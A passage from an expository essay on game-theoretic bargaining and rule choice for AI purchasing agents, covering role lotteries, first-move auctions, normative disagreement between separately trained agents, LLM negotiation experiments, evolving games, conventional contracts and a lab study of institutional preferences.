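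The agents could instead choose a protocol before they know their roles. The philosopher John Rawls used this idea to identify principles of justice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, his imagined parties choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their personal characteristics or their place in society. A simple version for protocols is a role lottery, in which the agents agree on the rules and then toss a coin to decide who makes the first offer.

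A role lottery removes an agent's reason to favour itself but doesn't give it a reason to want equality. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average amount it gets, so it is indifferent between a certain $20,000 and a coin toss for the whole $40,000. For the same reason, it is indifferent between alternating offers and a single final offer.

A self-interested agent may even prefer the more unequal protocol. In the earlier version of the laptop sale, a final offer split the $40,000 into $39,000 and $1,000, while haggling wasted $4,000 and left each side with $18,000. An agent with an even chance of either role expects $20,000 from the final offer, so it rejects haggling. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, notes more generally that parties with an equal chance of being anyone maximise their expected well-being by choosing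 the highest average. Rawls's difference principle, which favours the worst-off, would select haggling. Gustafsson argues that the parties would reject that principle even if they didn't know the probabilities.

Risk aversion can make agents prefer equality again. If an agent values money by its square root, a coin toss for $40,000 is worth the same to it as a guaranteed $10,000, and it prefers haggling to the lottery over final offers. But a company whose agents make thousands of small deals has little reason to avoid risk in any one of them.

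Most purchasing agents also know they are buying. The closest real case to a role lottery may be a company that buys and sells about equally often on the same platform and must accept one protocol for both.

### Bidding for the first move

If moving first is an advantage, the agents can compensate whoever moves second. *Equilibrium analysis of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games* (Li, 2015) proposes a procedure in which player 1 names a payment and player 2 chooses either the payment or the first move. The player who moves second receives the payment out of the sum, and the two bargain over the rest by alternating offers. As in cut-and-choose, player 2 will pick the better option, so player 1 does best to set a payment that makes both options equally good.

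When both laptop agents have δ = 0.5, the right payment is $10,000. Of the remaining $30,000, the first mover gets two-thirds, or $20,000, and the other agent gets $10,000 on top of the payment, so each ends with $20,000. When the agents are equally patient, the procedure always gives an even split.

The more patient agent gets a larger share of the gain even under methods that treat both agents alike. Li's formula gives player 1 a share of (1 − δ₂)/(2 − δ₁ − δ₂), so a seller with δ = 0.9 gets 83% against a buyer with δ = 0.5, whether it names the payment or responds to it. Tossing a coin for the first move gives the seller 86% on average, and making the interval between offers negligible gives it 87%.

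An auction that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein attribute to Hervé Moulin avoids this by limiting the role of time. Each player bids a probability, and the higher bidder proposes first. If the other player refuses, it makes a counter-proposal. If the higher bidder accepts the counter-proposal, a referee runs a lottery, and the deal takes effect only with the probability the higher bidder had bid.

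Suppose the seller wins the first move with a bid of 60%. The buyer can refuse the seller's offer and demand almost everything, which gives the buyer a 60% chance of nearly $40,000. The seller must therefore offer the buyer about $24,000 at the start. A higher bid wins the first move but makes that move less valuable, so risk-neutral players bid up to 50% and split the sum evenly. If delay has no effect, patience gives neither side an advantage.

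Binmore and colleagues question whether "auctioning of fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining in the usual sense. The auction also requires a referee who will cancel a deal that both sides want. A patient seller has no reason to agree to the auction, because a coin toss followed by alternating offers would give the seller 86%. Agents that disagree about the price will also disagree about which symmetric protocol to use.

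Competition can reduce the effect of a trader's own patience on the price it gets. Li also argues that in markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, everyone trades at one price, which depends on the average patience of each side. An impatient seller then gets the same terms as a patient one, because buyers who try to exploit its impatience must compete with each other to trade with it.

### Negotiating over how to negotiate

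Agreeing on a protocol is itself a negotiation, which needs its own protocol, and so on without end. When a fixed sum is at stake, negotiating over the protocol doesn't change the problem. Suppose a buyer and a seller have $40,000 to divide, and can choose to let the seller make a final offer, let the buyer make one, or toss a weighted coin to decide who does. A coin that favours the seller 70 to 30 is worth about $28,000 to the seller and $12,000 to the buyer. Every division of the money matches some weighting of the coin, so risk-neutral agents who bargain over the weighting are still bargaining over how to divide the $40,000.

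The regress can stop at a rule that upholds itself. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson call a constitution self-stable if a society voting under the constitution's own rules would not change it. They argue that only self-stable constitutions last.

But a self-stable rule may be unfair. If the seller alone chooses the protocol, it will never vote to give up that power, so it keeps everything. If both agents must consent, one of them will veto any change to how the sum is divided, so the default remains. The mathematician Slinko describes a related result by Koray from 2000. Among voting rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous choices, only dictatorships always select themselves when voters use them to choose a voting rule.

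Another reply is that the regress ends because either side can walk away. An outside option, such as another supplier, limits what an agent will accept, but in alternating offers it affects the price only if it is better than the deal the agent would get by staying. Suppose both laptop agents have δ = 0.9 and the seller moves first, so the buyer expects a gain of $18,947. An alternative supplier worth $15,000 to the buyer would not change the price, because the buyer would not leave. If the alternative is worth $25,000, the seller must match it and keeps $15,000.

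The more conventional calculation gives each side its outside option and splits the rest. By that method, the $15,000 alternative would raise the buyer's gain to $27,500. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested both predictions with people and found that the strategic one performed well compared with the conventional one.

Agents with outside options still need a protocol, because the value of being able to leave depends on when they may do so. The calculation assumes that an agent can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. If it can leave after the other side refuses its offer, as in a quick deal by telephone, it can threaten to leave unless the other side accepts. Binmore and colleagues report that several equilibria then exist, and the other side believes the threat in only some of them.

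Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, find a similar gap in a market with one seller and two buyers. If the buyers value the item at $100 and $60, the outside option principle predicts a price of $60 when everyone is very patient. But any price from $50 to $100 can occur in equilibrium, and costly delay or a sale to the buyer who values the item less is also possible.

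Agents avoid the regress when somebody else has already fixed the rules. A trading platform can make alternating offers the default and choose at random who goes first, and an agent that wants to trade there must accept this. The platform then chooses the protocol, and its interests may differ from those of both agents.

### Agents with different standards of fairness

Two agents may both want a fair deal and still fail to agree on one. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider companies that train their agents separately and then let them interact. They define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, where the players have conflicting preferences over those equilibria. The players can choose among them using a welfare function, which scores the possible outcomes. The function is impartial if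 swapping the players doesn't change the score.

If the players' positions are symmetric, every impartial welfare function recommends the same solution, a fair coin toss between the players' favourite equilibria, but if the positions are asymmetric, the functions may recommend different solutions. In one of the paper's games, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1; if both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each; and if they choose differently, they get nothing.

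| Standard | What it maximises | Recommended choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The total | Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller payoff | Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | The product of the payoffs | Coin toss | 3, 1.5 on average |

A utilitarian agent and an egalitarian agent would each choose a different composer and get nothing, although each follows a reasonable standard.

Stastny and colleagues tested this in four repeated games. Two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, the Bach or Stravinsky game and a modified coin game, each have several. One learning algorithm maximised a given welfare function and punished partners that departed from it. Another, LOLA, optimised the agent's own reward while accounting for how its partner would learn.

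Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the first pair of games. In the second pair, they did somewhat worse than agents trained together if they used the same welfare function, and much worse if they used different ones. In the modified coin game, where the best possible score is 1, two separately trained utilitarian agents scored 0.82. A utilitarian agent paired with one that also penalised inequality scored 0.12, partly because agents treated some moves that followed the other's welfare function as cheating and punished them.

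The LOLA agents had no explicit standard of fairness, but in the Bach or Stravinsky game, separate training runs still settled on different equilibria, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. Removing concern for fairness doesn't solve this problem, because self-interested agents still need a way to choose among equilibria and may learn incompatible ones.

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. A norm consists of acceptable ways to play, a test for departures from them, and a punishment. The adaptive agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and picks again from it if its partner seems to be following another function in the set. It punishes only behaviour that it classes as defection. When the utilitarian agent met a partner willing to use either standard, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69.

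However, being flexible can lower a player's payoff. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, if player 1 insists on Bach and player 2 accepts either composer, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If player 2 insists on Stravinsky and player 1 accepts either, both get 2. Each player does better by insisting when the other is flexible, but if both insist, they get nothing. Choosing whether to insist is therefore another game of Chicken.

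Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in such games. If two agents follow different standards and neither can be exploited, each gets at most the lower of its payoffs under the two standards. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, player 1 gets at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, which is worse than the result under either standard.

The experiments used small networks and assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs exactly. Language-model agents have an advantage over those networks because they can discuss which standard to use. But a company could still instruct its agent to argue for whichever standard pays the company most.

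### What language models do with the first offer

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggests that going first matters even less to language models than theory predicts. In 9,840 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over the quantity and price of an order. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The prompts stated both agents' discount factors. The agents had up to ten rounds to reach a deal and earned nothing if they failed.

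When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got 54.1% of the gain if they proposed first and 52.8% if they proposed second, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Rubinstein's formula, which ignores the buyer's private information, gives an average difference of 8 points across the four combinations of patience in the experiment. On a $40,000 gain, proposing first would be worth $3,200 according to the formula and about $520 according to the observed results.

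Patience had a larger effect, though this too was smaller than predicted. When the buyer had δ = 0.4 and the seller 0.9, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the gain, but buyers got 40.2%. With the values reversed, theory predicted about 91%, but buyers got 70.9%. The experimental factors explained only 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

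These more equal results took longer to reach. The agents finished in 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. They reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and obtained 95.4% of the possible gain before discounting for delay, but only 66.2% after.

The results behind the averages also differ widely between models. When each model bargained with itself, buyers got 38% with GPT-5.2, 54% with Gemini-3-Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max. When Qwen3-Max sold to the other two companies' leading models, it kept only 27% on average. Randomly choosing who makes the first offer would do little to correct an imbalance that large.

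The evidence on proposer order is mixed. In simulated camera sales, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a lower average price when the buyer made the first offer. One possible reason is anchoring, in which an opening number influences what the other side considers reasonable. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites research in which people's opening offers predicted the final price. Anchoring doesn't depend on delay making a deal less valuable, so it could give the first mover an advantage even when offers are fast. It may have had less effect in the supply-chain experiment, where the prompts included the profit formulas and discount factors.

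An agent can also make a poor first offer. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers exchanged only numbers, and any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suited both. Every language-model buyer opened at exactly $225,000. People opened near the middle and reliably settled at about $230,000. Two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, weakened their position as sellers by revealing their limits early. Stronger models may not make the same mistake.

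A formal protocol can still help agents reach a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models. In free conversation, the models reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of trials, and both rose to 100% with structured alternating offers. A three-party task succeeded only 4.2% of the time, too rarely to show how the models would divide a sum among three parties.

Companies may gain more from changing an agent's instructions than from contesting the order of offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* distinguishes how much a company actually loses from delay from the discount factor (δ) in its agent's prompt, which the company can set freely. The best setting varied by role and model, and wasn't always maximum patience. If both companies set δ to the same value close to 1 and both agents believed it, Rubinstein's formula would give a nearly even split. If one agent's δ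 were 0.99 and the other's 0.999, the less patient agent would get only about 9%, even if it made the first offer. But any agent can claim to be patient, so neither has much reason to believe the other outside an experiment that presents both values as facts.

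## Populations in which strategies and games evolve together

Frey and Atkisson's two agents stay together, inspect the neighbouring games and move to one they prefer. But many rules spread without anyone inspecting them. Traders adopt the contract that successful traders use, and a company may set up its purchasing agent like a competitor's agent that did well. In models of this process, agents in a population copy whatever has earned the highest payoff so far, so a game can spread even if no agent understands it.

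Copying depends only on present results, so a strategy or a game spreads if the agents that have it earn more than the others, given how everyone currently behaves.

### One round of copying

The mathematics comes from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* traces it to R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 tried to explain why many mammals have about as many males as females. The standard model is replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In its simplest form, a strategy's share of the population in the next generation is its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff.

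Suppose half of a large population of purchasing agents send real supplier files and half send doctored ones, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual honesty, 1 each for mutual cheating, and 5 and 0 if only one cheats). Against a random partner, an honest agent earns 1.5 on average and a cheat earns 3, so the population average is 2.25. The honest share then falls from 1/2 to 1/3 (1/2 × 1.5/2.25). The average payoff drops to 1.89 because there are fewer honest agents to exploit, but cheats still earn more than honest agents, so their share keeps growing.

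With the escrow service, honest agents in the same population earn 2 on average and cheats earn 1, so the honest share rises instead, from 1/2 to 2/3. *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* points out that a strategy's success also depends on how common it already is. Here, honest agents gain more from escrow as their share grows.

### Agents that copy games as well

In *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, Sadekar and colleagues let agents copy games as well as strategies. Each agent has a strategy, either cooperate or defect, and its own payoff table. When two agents meet, they play once under each table. An agent then compares its earnings with another agent's. The more the other agent has earned, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy, table or both. All the tables have the same total payoff. Without that restriction, the whole population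 ended up with the table that had the largest total.

When agents could copy only strategies, about half of them ended up cooperating, however many cooperated at the start. When they could also copy games, cooperation tended to take over if more than half the agents cooperated at the start, and to die out if fewer did.

The fixed totals may explain this. Among cooperators, the agents that do best have tables that reward mutual cooperation highly, which leaves less for cheating a cooperator. Among defectors, the agents that do best have tables that reward mutual defection highly, which leaves less for anyone who cooperates alone. In both cases, the games that spread reinforce the behaviour that is already common. Most of the surviving games were Stag Hunts. The rest were mainly Prisoner's Dilemmas in populations that started with few cooperators, and games like Bruns's Concord in those that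 started with many.

Cooperation was easier when agents had fixed neighbours. On a grid where agents copied games a tenth as often as strategies, cooperation took over whatever the initial share of cooperators. In networks with a few highly connected agents, three cooperators in those positions were enough to turn about 2,000 of 2,500 agents into cooperators. These advantages generally shrank when agents copied games as often as strategies.

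*Evolutionary Game Selection Leads to Emergent Inequality* (Mengesha and Roy, University of Amsterdam, 2025) adapts this design to track wealth and the speed of learning instead of cooperation. Each agent has its own payoff table, which gives it 1 if both players choose the first action, 0 if both choose the second, U if only the agent chooses the first, and V if only its opponent does. Before playing, each agent moves its U and V towards the opponent's, so neither can impose its own game. If one has U = 0.2 and the other U = 0.8, full dependence gives both 0.5, while half dependence gives them 0.35 and 0.65.

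Wealth became unequal despite this even-handed compromise. All agents started with nothing, and after 100 rounds the Gini coefficient was 0.12 when tables could differ in total value and 0.41 when Mengesha and Roy equalised the totals. In the first case, the population moved towards one kind of game that gave both players high payoffs. In the second, it split between games that put most of their value in a single cell. Agents with different games of this kind did badly together, because averaging two such tables dilutes the high-value cell of each.

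Mengesha and Roy also varied three features of the agents and their surroundings:

- **Network:** three kinds of starting network gave similar results. Agents kept forming links with others of similar wealth and dropping the rest, so the networks all converged on the same structure.
- **Rationality:** more rational agents converged on shared games faster, but only up to a point. Near-perfect players coordinate well in almost any game, so they gain less by switching.
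- **Risk aversion:** more of it slowed convergence, and had a stronger effect than rationality. However, the paper defines its risk parameter in two opposite ways, so this result is hard to interpret.

A population's history can matter even when agents don't copy games. In *Choosing a future based on the past* (2015), Bednar, Jones-Rooy and Page modelled agents that start each new game with habits from earlier ones. The best institution to add depended on which games the agents had already played. Agents that had learned to take turns could become more selfish in a later Stag Hunt than agents that had learned to be selfish.

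### How better payoffs can destroy cooperation

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, found that evolving payoffs can destroy established cooperation. In their model, players repeatedly play a donation game. A player who cooperates loses C and gives its partner a benefit B, so each player gets B − C when both cooperate. At the start, B is 3 and C is 1. If only strategies evolve, cooperation soon becomes common.

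Stewart and Plotkin then allowed mutations in the payoffs, with the condition that a larger benefit also costs more. In their main simulation, each extra unit of cost adds 1.25 units of benefit:

| Cost of cooperating | Benefit to the partner | Each player's gain from mutual cooperation | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 13 | 4 | 1.44 |

Among cooperators, a player with higher stakes earns more, so higher stakes spread. But cooperation in repeated games depends on the ratio of benefit to cost, shown in the last column. By Stewart and Plotkin's formula, a strategy that always repays cooperation and forgives one defection in three can resist every rival strategy only while this ratio is above 1.5. The ratio drops below 1.5 once the cost passes 7. As it falls, fewer cooperative strategies can resist their rivals, and defectors take over.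 The average payoff often falls too, although mutual cooperation would now yield more than ever.

Each step towards higher stakes brings an immediate benefit, and no player foresees the collapse. Frey and Atkisson's agents have foresight, so they would avoid this mistake.

Whether cooperation collapses depends on which changes to the payoffs are possible. If benefits can rise without raising costs, cooperation survives. If costs rise faster than benefits and each mutation affects only the player that has it, cooperation becomes more common, though it yields a smaller payoff. When Stewart and Plotkin let exploited cooperators recover part of their loss, the Prisoner's Dilemma became a form of Chicken, and players took turns cooperating.

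Other models also give mixed results. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), mutual cooperation moves a pair to a more profitable game. This reward promoted cooperation in the donation game but inhibited it in a game like Chicken. In *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025), payoffs that respond to the population's behaviour sometimes sustain cooperation where fixed payoffs would not.

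### Contracts that survive mistakes

Cooperation is only part of fairness, since two sides can cooperate on very unequal terms. Customary contracts raise this problem. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000), a study of farming in Illinois, argues that a standard contract perpetuates itself by shaping what people expect and consider fair.

Young (1998), in *Conventional Contracts*, asked which contracts last when two groups, such as landowners and tenants, bargain over many generations. Each round pairs members of the two groups at random, and each person names a contract. If both name the same one, they get its payoffs; otherwise they get nothing. People usually name the contract that would have given them the highest payoff against the other group's recent choices. Sometimes they repeat their previous choice, and occasionally they choose at random.

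Once everyone names the same contract, nobody gains by naming another, however unequal the contract is, so only a cluster of random mistakes can move the population to a different one. A contract is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare. In most cases, only one contract is stochastically stable. The population may adopt a different contract first, but the stable one is hard to leave relative to how easy it is to return to.

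Young's *Social Coordination and Social Change* (1996) gives an example about property in marriage. If women own everything, women get a payoff of 5 and men get 1, and the payoffs are reversed if men own everything. Joint ownership gives both 3.

Suppose there are ten women and ten men, and in any round each has a 1% chance of naming a particular rival arrangement by mistake. When women own everything, two women who name male ownership are enough to upset the convention. Naming male ownership then gives men a 20% chance of getting 5, worth 1 on average, while naming female ownership gives them an 80% chance of getting 1, worth 0.8. Two women make this mistake together about once in 230 rounds. Upsetting joint ownership takes four mistakes in the same group, which happens about once in 250,000 rounds. The population may switch between the two unequal arrangements many times, but once it reaches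 joint ownership, it tends to stay there.

Nobody in this model wants equality, but unequal contracts are fragile because the side that gets little has little to lose by trying something else. Joint ownership would remain the most stable arrangement even if it gave each spouse a payoff of only 2.3, although the total would then be 4.6 instead of 6. Young proves more generally that the process selects contracts that are efficient (no other contract is better for everyone) and that come close to maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied group.

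Satisfaction here means a group's payoff as a fraction of the most it could get under any available contract. If one group could get at most $36 and the other at most $60, a contract that pays them $12 and $20 counts as balanced, because each gets a third of its maximum. The contract is fair by this measure even though the payoffs are unequal.

A large population could also keep an unfair contract for longer than matters in practice, even if the theory predicts a fair one eventually. With 100 people in each group, upsetting an unequal contract takes 17 simultaneous mistakes. At the same 1% rate and one round per second, that happens about once in 100 million years.

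### Deliberate deviations and large groups

In the marriage example, women's mistakes end the arrangement that favours women. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, considered this implausible because people who reject a customary contract usually want a better one, as when workers strike. In their model, people deviate only towards contracts that would benefit their own group.

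Deviants can now upset a contract only by persuading the other side to accept less. The table compares the two kinds of deviation for an unequal contract, which pays a rich group 5 and a poor group 1, and an equal contract, which pays both groups 3.

| Change of contract | Random mistakes needed | Deliberate deviations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal to equal | 25% of the rich | 62.5% of the poor |
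| Equal to unequal | 37.5% of the poor | 75% of the rich |

If the groups are the same size, the equal contract is harder to upset under both rules. So deliberate deviation alone doesn't remove fairness in this example, but it can with other payoffs. Naidu and colleagues compare contracts that pay the two groups 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. Random mistakes select 12 and 20, the balanced contract described above. Deliberate deviations select 5 and 60, the choice under the Nash standard, because its payoffs have the highest product.

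Group size matters because people deviate independently, so a large fraction of a group is more likely to deviate at the same time if the group is small. Suppose there are 100 rich people and 200 poor people. Then 125 of the poor must deliberately deviate to upset the unequal contract, but only 75 of the rich must do so to upset the equal one. The unequal contract is the more stable of the two when the poor outnumber the rich by more than 1.2 to 1.

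Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) show in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* that such a contract can persist even if it wastes value. An unequal contract that pays 4 and 1 produces a total of 5 instead of 6, but by their formula it is still the more stable one if all deviations are deliberate and the poor outnumber the rich by more than about 1.31 to 1. The same can happen when deviations are only partly deliberate, if the bias and the difference in group size are both large enough. It can also happen when poor people deal mostly with a few local partners while the rich deal more widely.

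When mistakes are random, group size has the opposite effect. A large group rarely makes enough mistakes to lose a contract that favours it. In the same example, the original unequal contract would be the more stable one if the rich outnumbered the poor by more than 1.5 to 1.

Experiments suggest that people's deviations are at least partly deliberate. Hwang and colleagues cite work by Lim and Neary in which 2.25% of subjects deviated when the best reply was also their preferred option, compared with 20.85% when it was not. But people also make fewer mistakes when they would lose more by them. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* combines both tendencies and finds that the egalitarian solution becomes the long-run norm. Its own experiments with people found both tendencies. The case for persistent inequality therefore depends both on what people want and on how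 often they deviate when they would lose a lot by it.

### What the fair result depends on

Young's result also requires that people can refuse a contract without being punished. In the earlier example, the contracts pay 5 and 1 or 3 and 3, mistakes are random, and the groups are of equal size. If both sides get nothing when they disagree, the equal contract is more stable. If the poor side instead loses 2 and the rich side loses nothing, perhaps because the poor cannot leave and must pay a penalty, the two contracts are equally stable. With any larger penalty, the unequal contract is more stable, because the poor side would lose too much by holding out for better terms. A purchasing agent that must complete its order today is in a similar position if the seller can wait.

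Contracts tend to be balanced when agents are free to refuse, make random mistakes and belong to groups of similar size. They tend to be unequal when agents make demands deliberately and the disadvantaged group is much larger, or when one side loses a lot by refusing. An online market in which thousands of small buyers face a few large sellers could easily meet the conditions for inequality.

Software agents also differ from the people in these models because many of them may run on the same language model and make the same mistake at the same time. Young argues that his result survives correlated changes if each affects only a small part of the population, but one model update could affect a large part. If one provider ran 40% of the sellers' agents, an update that accidentally made them all name a contract favouring buyers could overturn the equal contract in the example, since 37.5% is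 enough. A provider that ran 80% of the sellers' agents could deliberately overturn it in the sellers' favour, since buyers would give in once 75% of sellers insisted.

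## People choosing which game to play

Models of rule choice have to assume what agents want from a game. Frey and Atkisson suggested finding out by letting people play two games and pick one to play again. Frey later helped run such an experiment, reported in *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (Zhong, Jacoby and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 310 people online and paid them $9 an hour, plus a bonus that depended on their payoffs in the games. The participants had to play the game they chose, whereas people in earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock judged fictional societies without having to live under the rules they favoured.

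### Eight games and twelve choices

Each game had two players with two actions each. Three features could be present or absent, which gives eight combinations:

- Stability: the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.
- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to a high total. The researchers added this feature by doubling every payoff.
- Fairness: one player's payoffs, summed over all the outcomes, equal the other's.

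Efficiency means something different here than in Frey and Atkisson's model, where it means only that the chooser got its first choice.

Each participant played two games six times each, then chose one of them to play six more times. The two games always differed in a single feature, so there were 12 possible pairs. Each round, the software moved the participant to a new virtual table and picked their role at random. The two players didn't have to be online at the same time. The first player made a move and received a bonus estimated from how earlier players had responded, while the second saw the full result.

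Technical errors affected nine people, which left 301 choices, or about 25 per pair. The table covers ten of the pairs.

| Both games had | One game also had | Share choosing the extra feature | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the features | Efficiency | 86% | 73–100% |
| None of the features | Fairness | 55% | 38–72% |
| None of the features | Stability | 43% | 22–65% |
| Stability | Efficiency | 81% | 64–95% |
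| Stability | Fairness | 65% | 43–83% |
| Efficiency | Fairness | 72% | 55–86% |
| Efficiency | Stability | 50% | 29–71% |
| Fairness | Efficiency | 88% | 76–100% |
| Fairness | Stability | 67% | 52–84% |
| Efficiency and fairness | Stability | 63% | 45–82% |

In every comparison, a large majority chose the more efficient game, as expected. Doubling every payoff doesn't change how anyone should play, so a person who wants more money should always choose the doubled game. Between 12% and 19% didn't, which gives a rough idea of how many choices were careless or swayed by a few unlucky rounds. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that doubling may have exaggerated the preference for efficiency, and plan to multiply payoffs by only 1.5 in future.

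The results other than the three on efficiency are much less certain. Only two of their intervals exclude an even split, and one of those barely does. Zhong and colleagues conclude that fairness appeals more once a game is efficient, because its share rises from 55% to 72%, but the intervals imply a margin of error of about 23 points on that 17-point rise. The paper also gives the 72% figure as 55% in one place, with the same interval as for fairness alone. That is probably a copying mistake, but if 55% were right, there would be no rise.

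### Fair games for people who don't know their role

The study's definition of fairness matches none of the three meanings used so far. A symmetric game always has equal payoff sums, but a game with equal sums can be very lopsided in practice. Here is one that would count as both stable and fair:

| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses top** | 5, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **A chooses bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 4 |

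Each player's payoffs add up to 6. But A does better playing top whatever B does, and B's best reply to top is left, so the only equilibrium gives A 5 and B 1. B's total matches A's only because it includes a 4 in a cell that sensible players never reach.

The random roles matter even more, because a participant who expects to be A half the time and B the other half earns an average of 3 a round from this equilibrium, the same as from a game that pays both players 3. Each game has an expected payoff of 18 over six rounds, so, as with a role lottery, someone who wants only money has no reason to prefer either.

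If the roles were fixed in advance, A would earn 30 and B would earn 6 in the lopsided game, and each would earn 18 in the equal one. A selfish A would then choose the lopsided game. The 72% who added fairness to an efficient game may have cared about equality, disliked risk or found the fair game easier to follow. They didn't have to give up an advantage to make the game fair, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the stronger side would choose if it knew its role.

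### Stable games worked, but people didn't prefer them

Zhong and colleagues also measured how well people did in each game. They counted a round as cooperative if it ended with a nonzero payoff, which is a looser standard than cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Other features | Cooperation without stability | Cooperation with stability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 94% |
| Efficiency | 56% | 89% |
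| Fairness | 48% | 93% |
| Efficiency and fairness | 49% | 95% |

Stability had by far the largest effect, and these effects are estimated to within about seven percentage points. In the simplest pair, stability raised cooperation from 49% to 94%. If successful rounds pay about the same in both games, that increase is worth nearly as much to a player as doubling every payoff. Yet only 43% chose stability, while 86% chose the doubled payoffs.

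Zhong and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that six rounds are too few to judge a game, and they propose comparing six rounds with 15 to 20. Participants saw a complete result only when they played second, which was about half the time, so they had even less information than six complete results would have given them. By contrast, they could see a doubled payoff in the table before anyone played.

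The paper also concludes that the order in which a group improves its rules can affect where it ends up. Suppose a group starts with none of the features and can add one at a time. If it already has stability, 81% of people want to add efficiency, but if it already has efficiency, only 50% want to add stability. Both routes lead to the same game, but a group that adds efficiency first may see little reason to add stability. Zhong and colleagues call this institutional lock-in. In their games, groups with only efficiency cooperate in 56% of rounds, compared with 89% for groups with both features.

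The risk seems real, but the figures don't establish it. Only 43% want to start with stability, but a majority favours every step if the order is efficiency (86%), then fairness (72%), then stability (63%). Even with the lower figure of 55% for fairness, every step would still pass a majority vote. A rule requiring everyone's consent would probably fail at the first step, since not everyone favoured even efficiency.

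These participants each chose a game alone and then played it with strangers, so nobody had to persuade a partner who preferred the other game.

### Binmore's order of stability, efficiency and fairness

Zhong and colleagues compare their results with a proposal by Ken Binmore, one of the economists behind the outside option experiment. As they read his book *Natural Justice* (2005), people developing their institutions look first for stability, then efficiency, then fairness. The participants instead put efficiency first by a wide margin, and the data don't show whether stability or fairness came second.

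Binmore's ordering of stability and efficiency before fairness is mainly about which rules can last. He uses "social contract" to mean the common understandings that let people coordinate. *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice* (Widerquist, 2009) summarises his view that a social contract must be stable and efficient to succeed, but that many are both, and people can choose a fair one from among them. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) argues that without outside enforcement only equilibria survive, because people keep to them out of self-interest. Binmore thinks fairness evolved as a way of choosing among equilibria.

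The purchasing agents' exchange of supplier files shows why there is a choice to make. Suppose they exchange files every month, under the original Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. They can punish a cheat by cheating in later months, which would leave each with 1 a month. According to the folk theorem, patient players who can observe each other can sustain any pattern of play that gives both of them more than 1 a month.

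Permanent honesty, which pays 3 each, is one such pattern. In another, B is always honest and A cheats every second month, so A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1. Both patterns are stable. Both are also efficient, meaning that neither agent can gain unless the other loses. Only a norm of fairness favours the first. Binmore adds that such norms help determine how people balance power, rather than replacing it.

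Binmore considers an arrangement stable if people have no reason to abandon it, whereas a stable game in the experiment is one with a single equilibrium, so players can't use fairness to choose between equilibria. Fairness should help most in games with several equilibria, where players can take turns at getting their favourite. Binmore's example is a couple who go to a boxing match one day and the ballet the next. The participants couldn't take turns because they met a new partner every round, which may be why fairness didn't improve cooperation in the games without stability.

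The results are evidence against Binmore's order as a description of what people choose, at least after a few rounds, but not as an account of what works. Even after rereading Binmore's book, Widerquist was unsure how much Binmore thinks fairness affects which social contracts people will accept. An experiment in which nobody knows their role can't settle that either.

### Overlooking how others will respond

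Stability helps a player by changing what the other player does, and people often miss such effects. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) argue in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* that voters themselves cause some bad policies, because they underestimate how much a new rule will change behaviour.

Take the file exchange again, played once, and add a fee of 3 for sending a doctored file:

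| | B sends the real file | B sends a doctored file |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends the real file** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A sends a doctored file** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

No payoff is higher than before, and several are lower. But honesty is now the better choice for each agent whatever the other does, so both earn 3 instead of 1. Bruns calls this game Concord.

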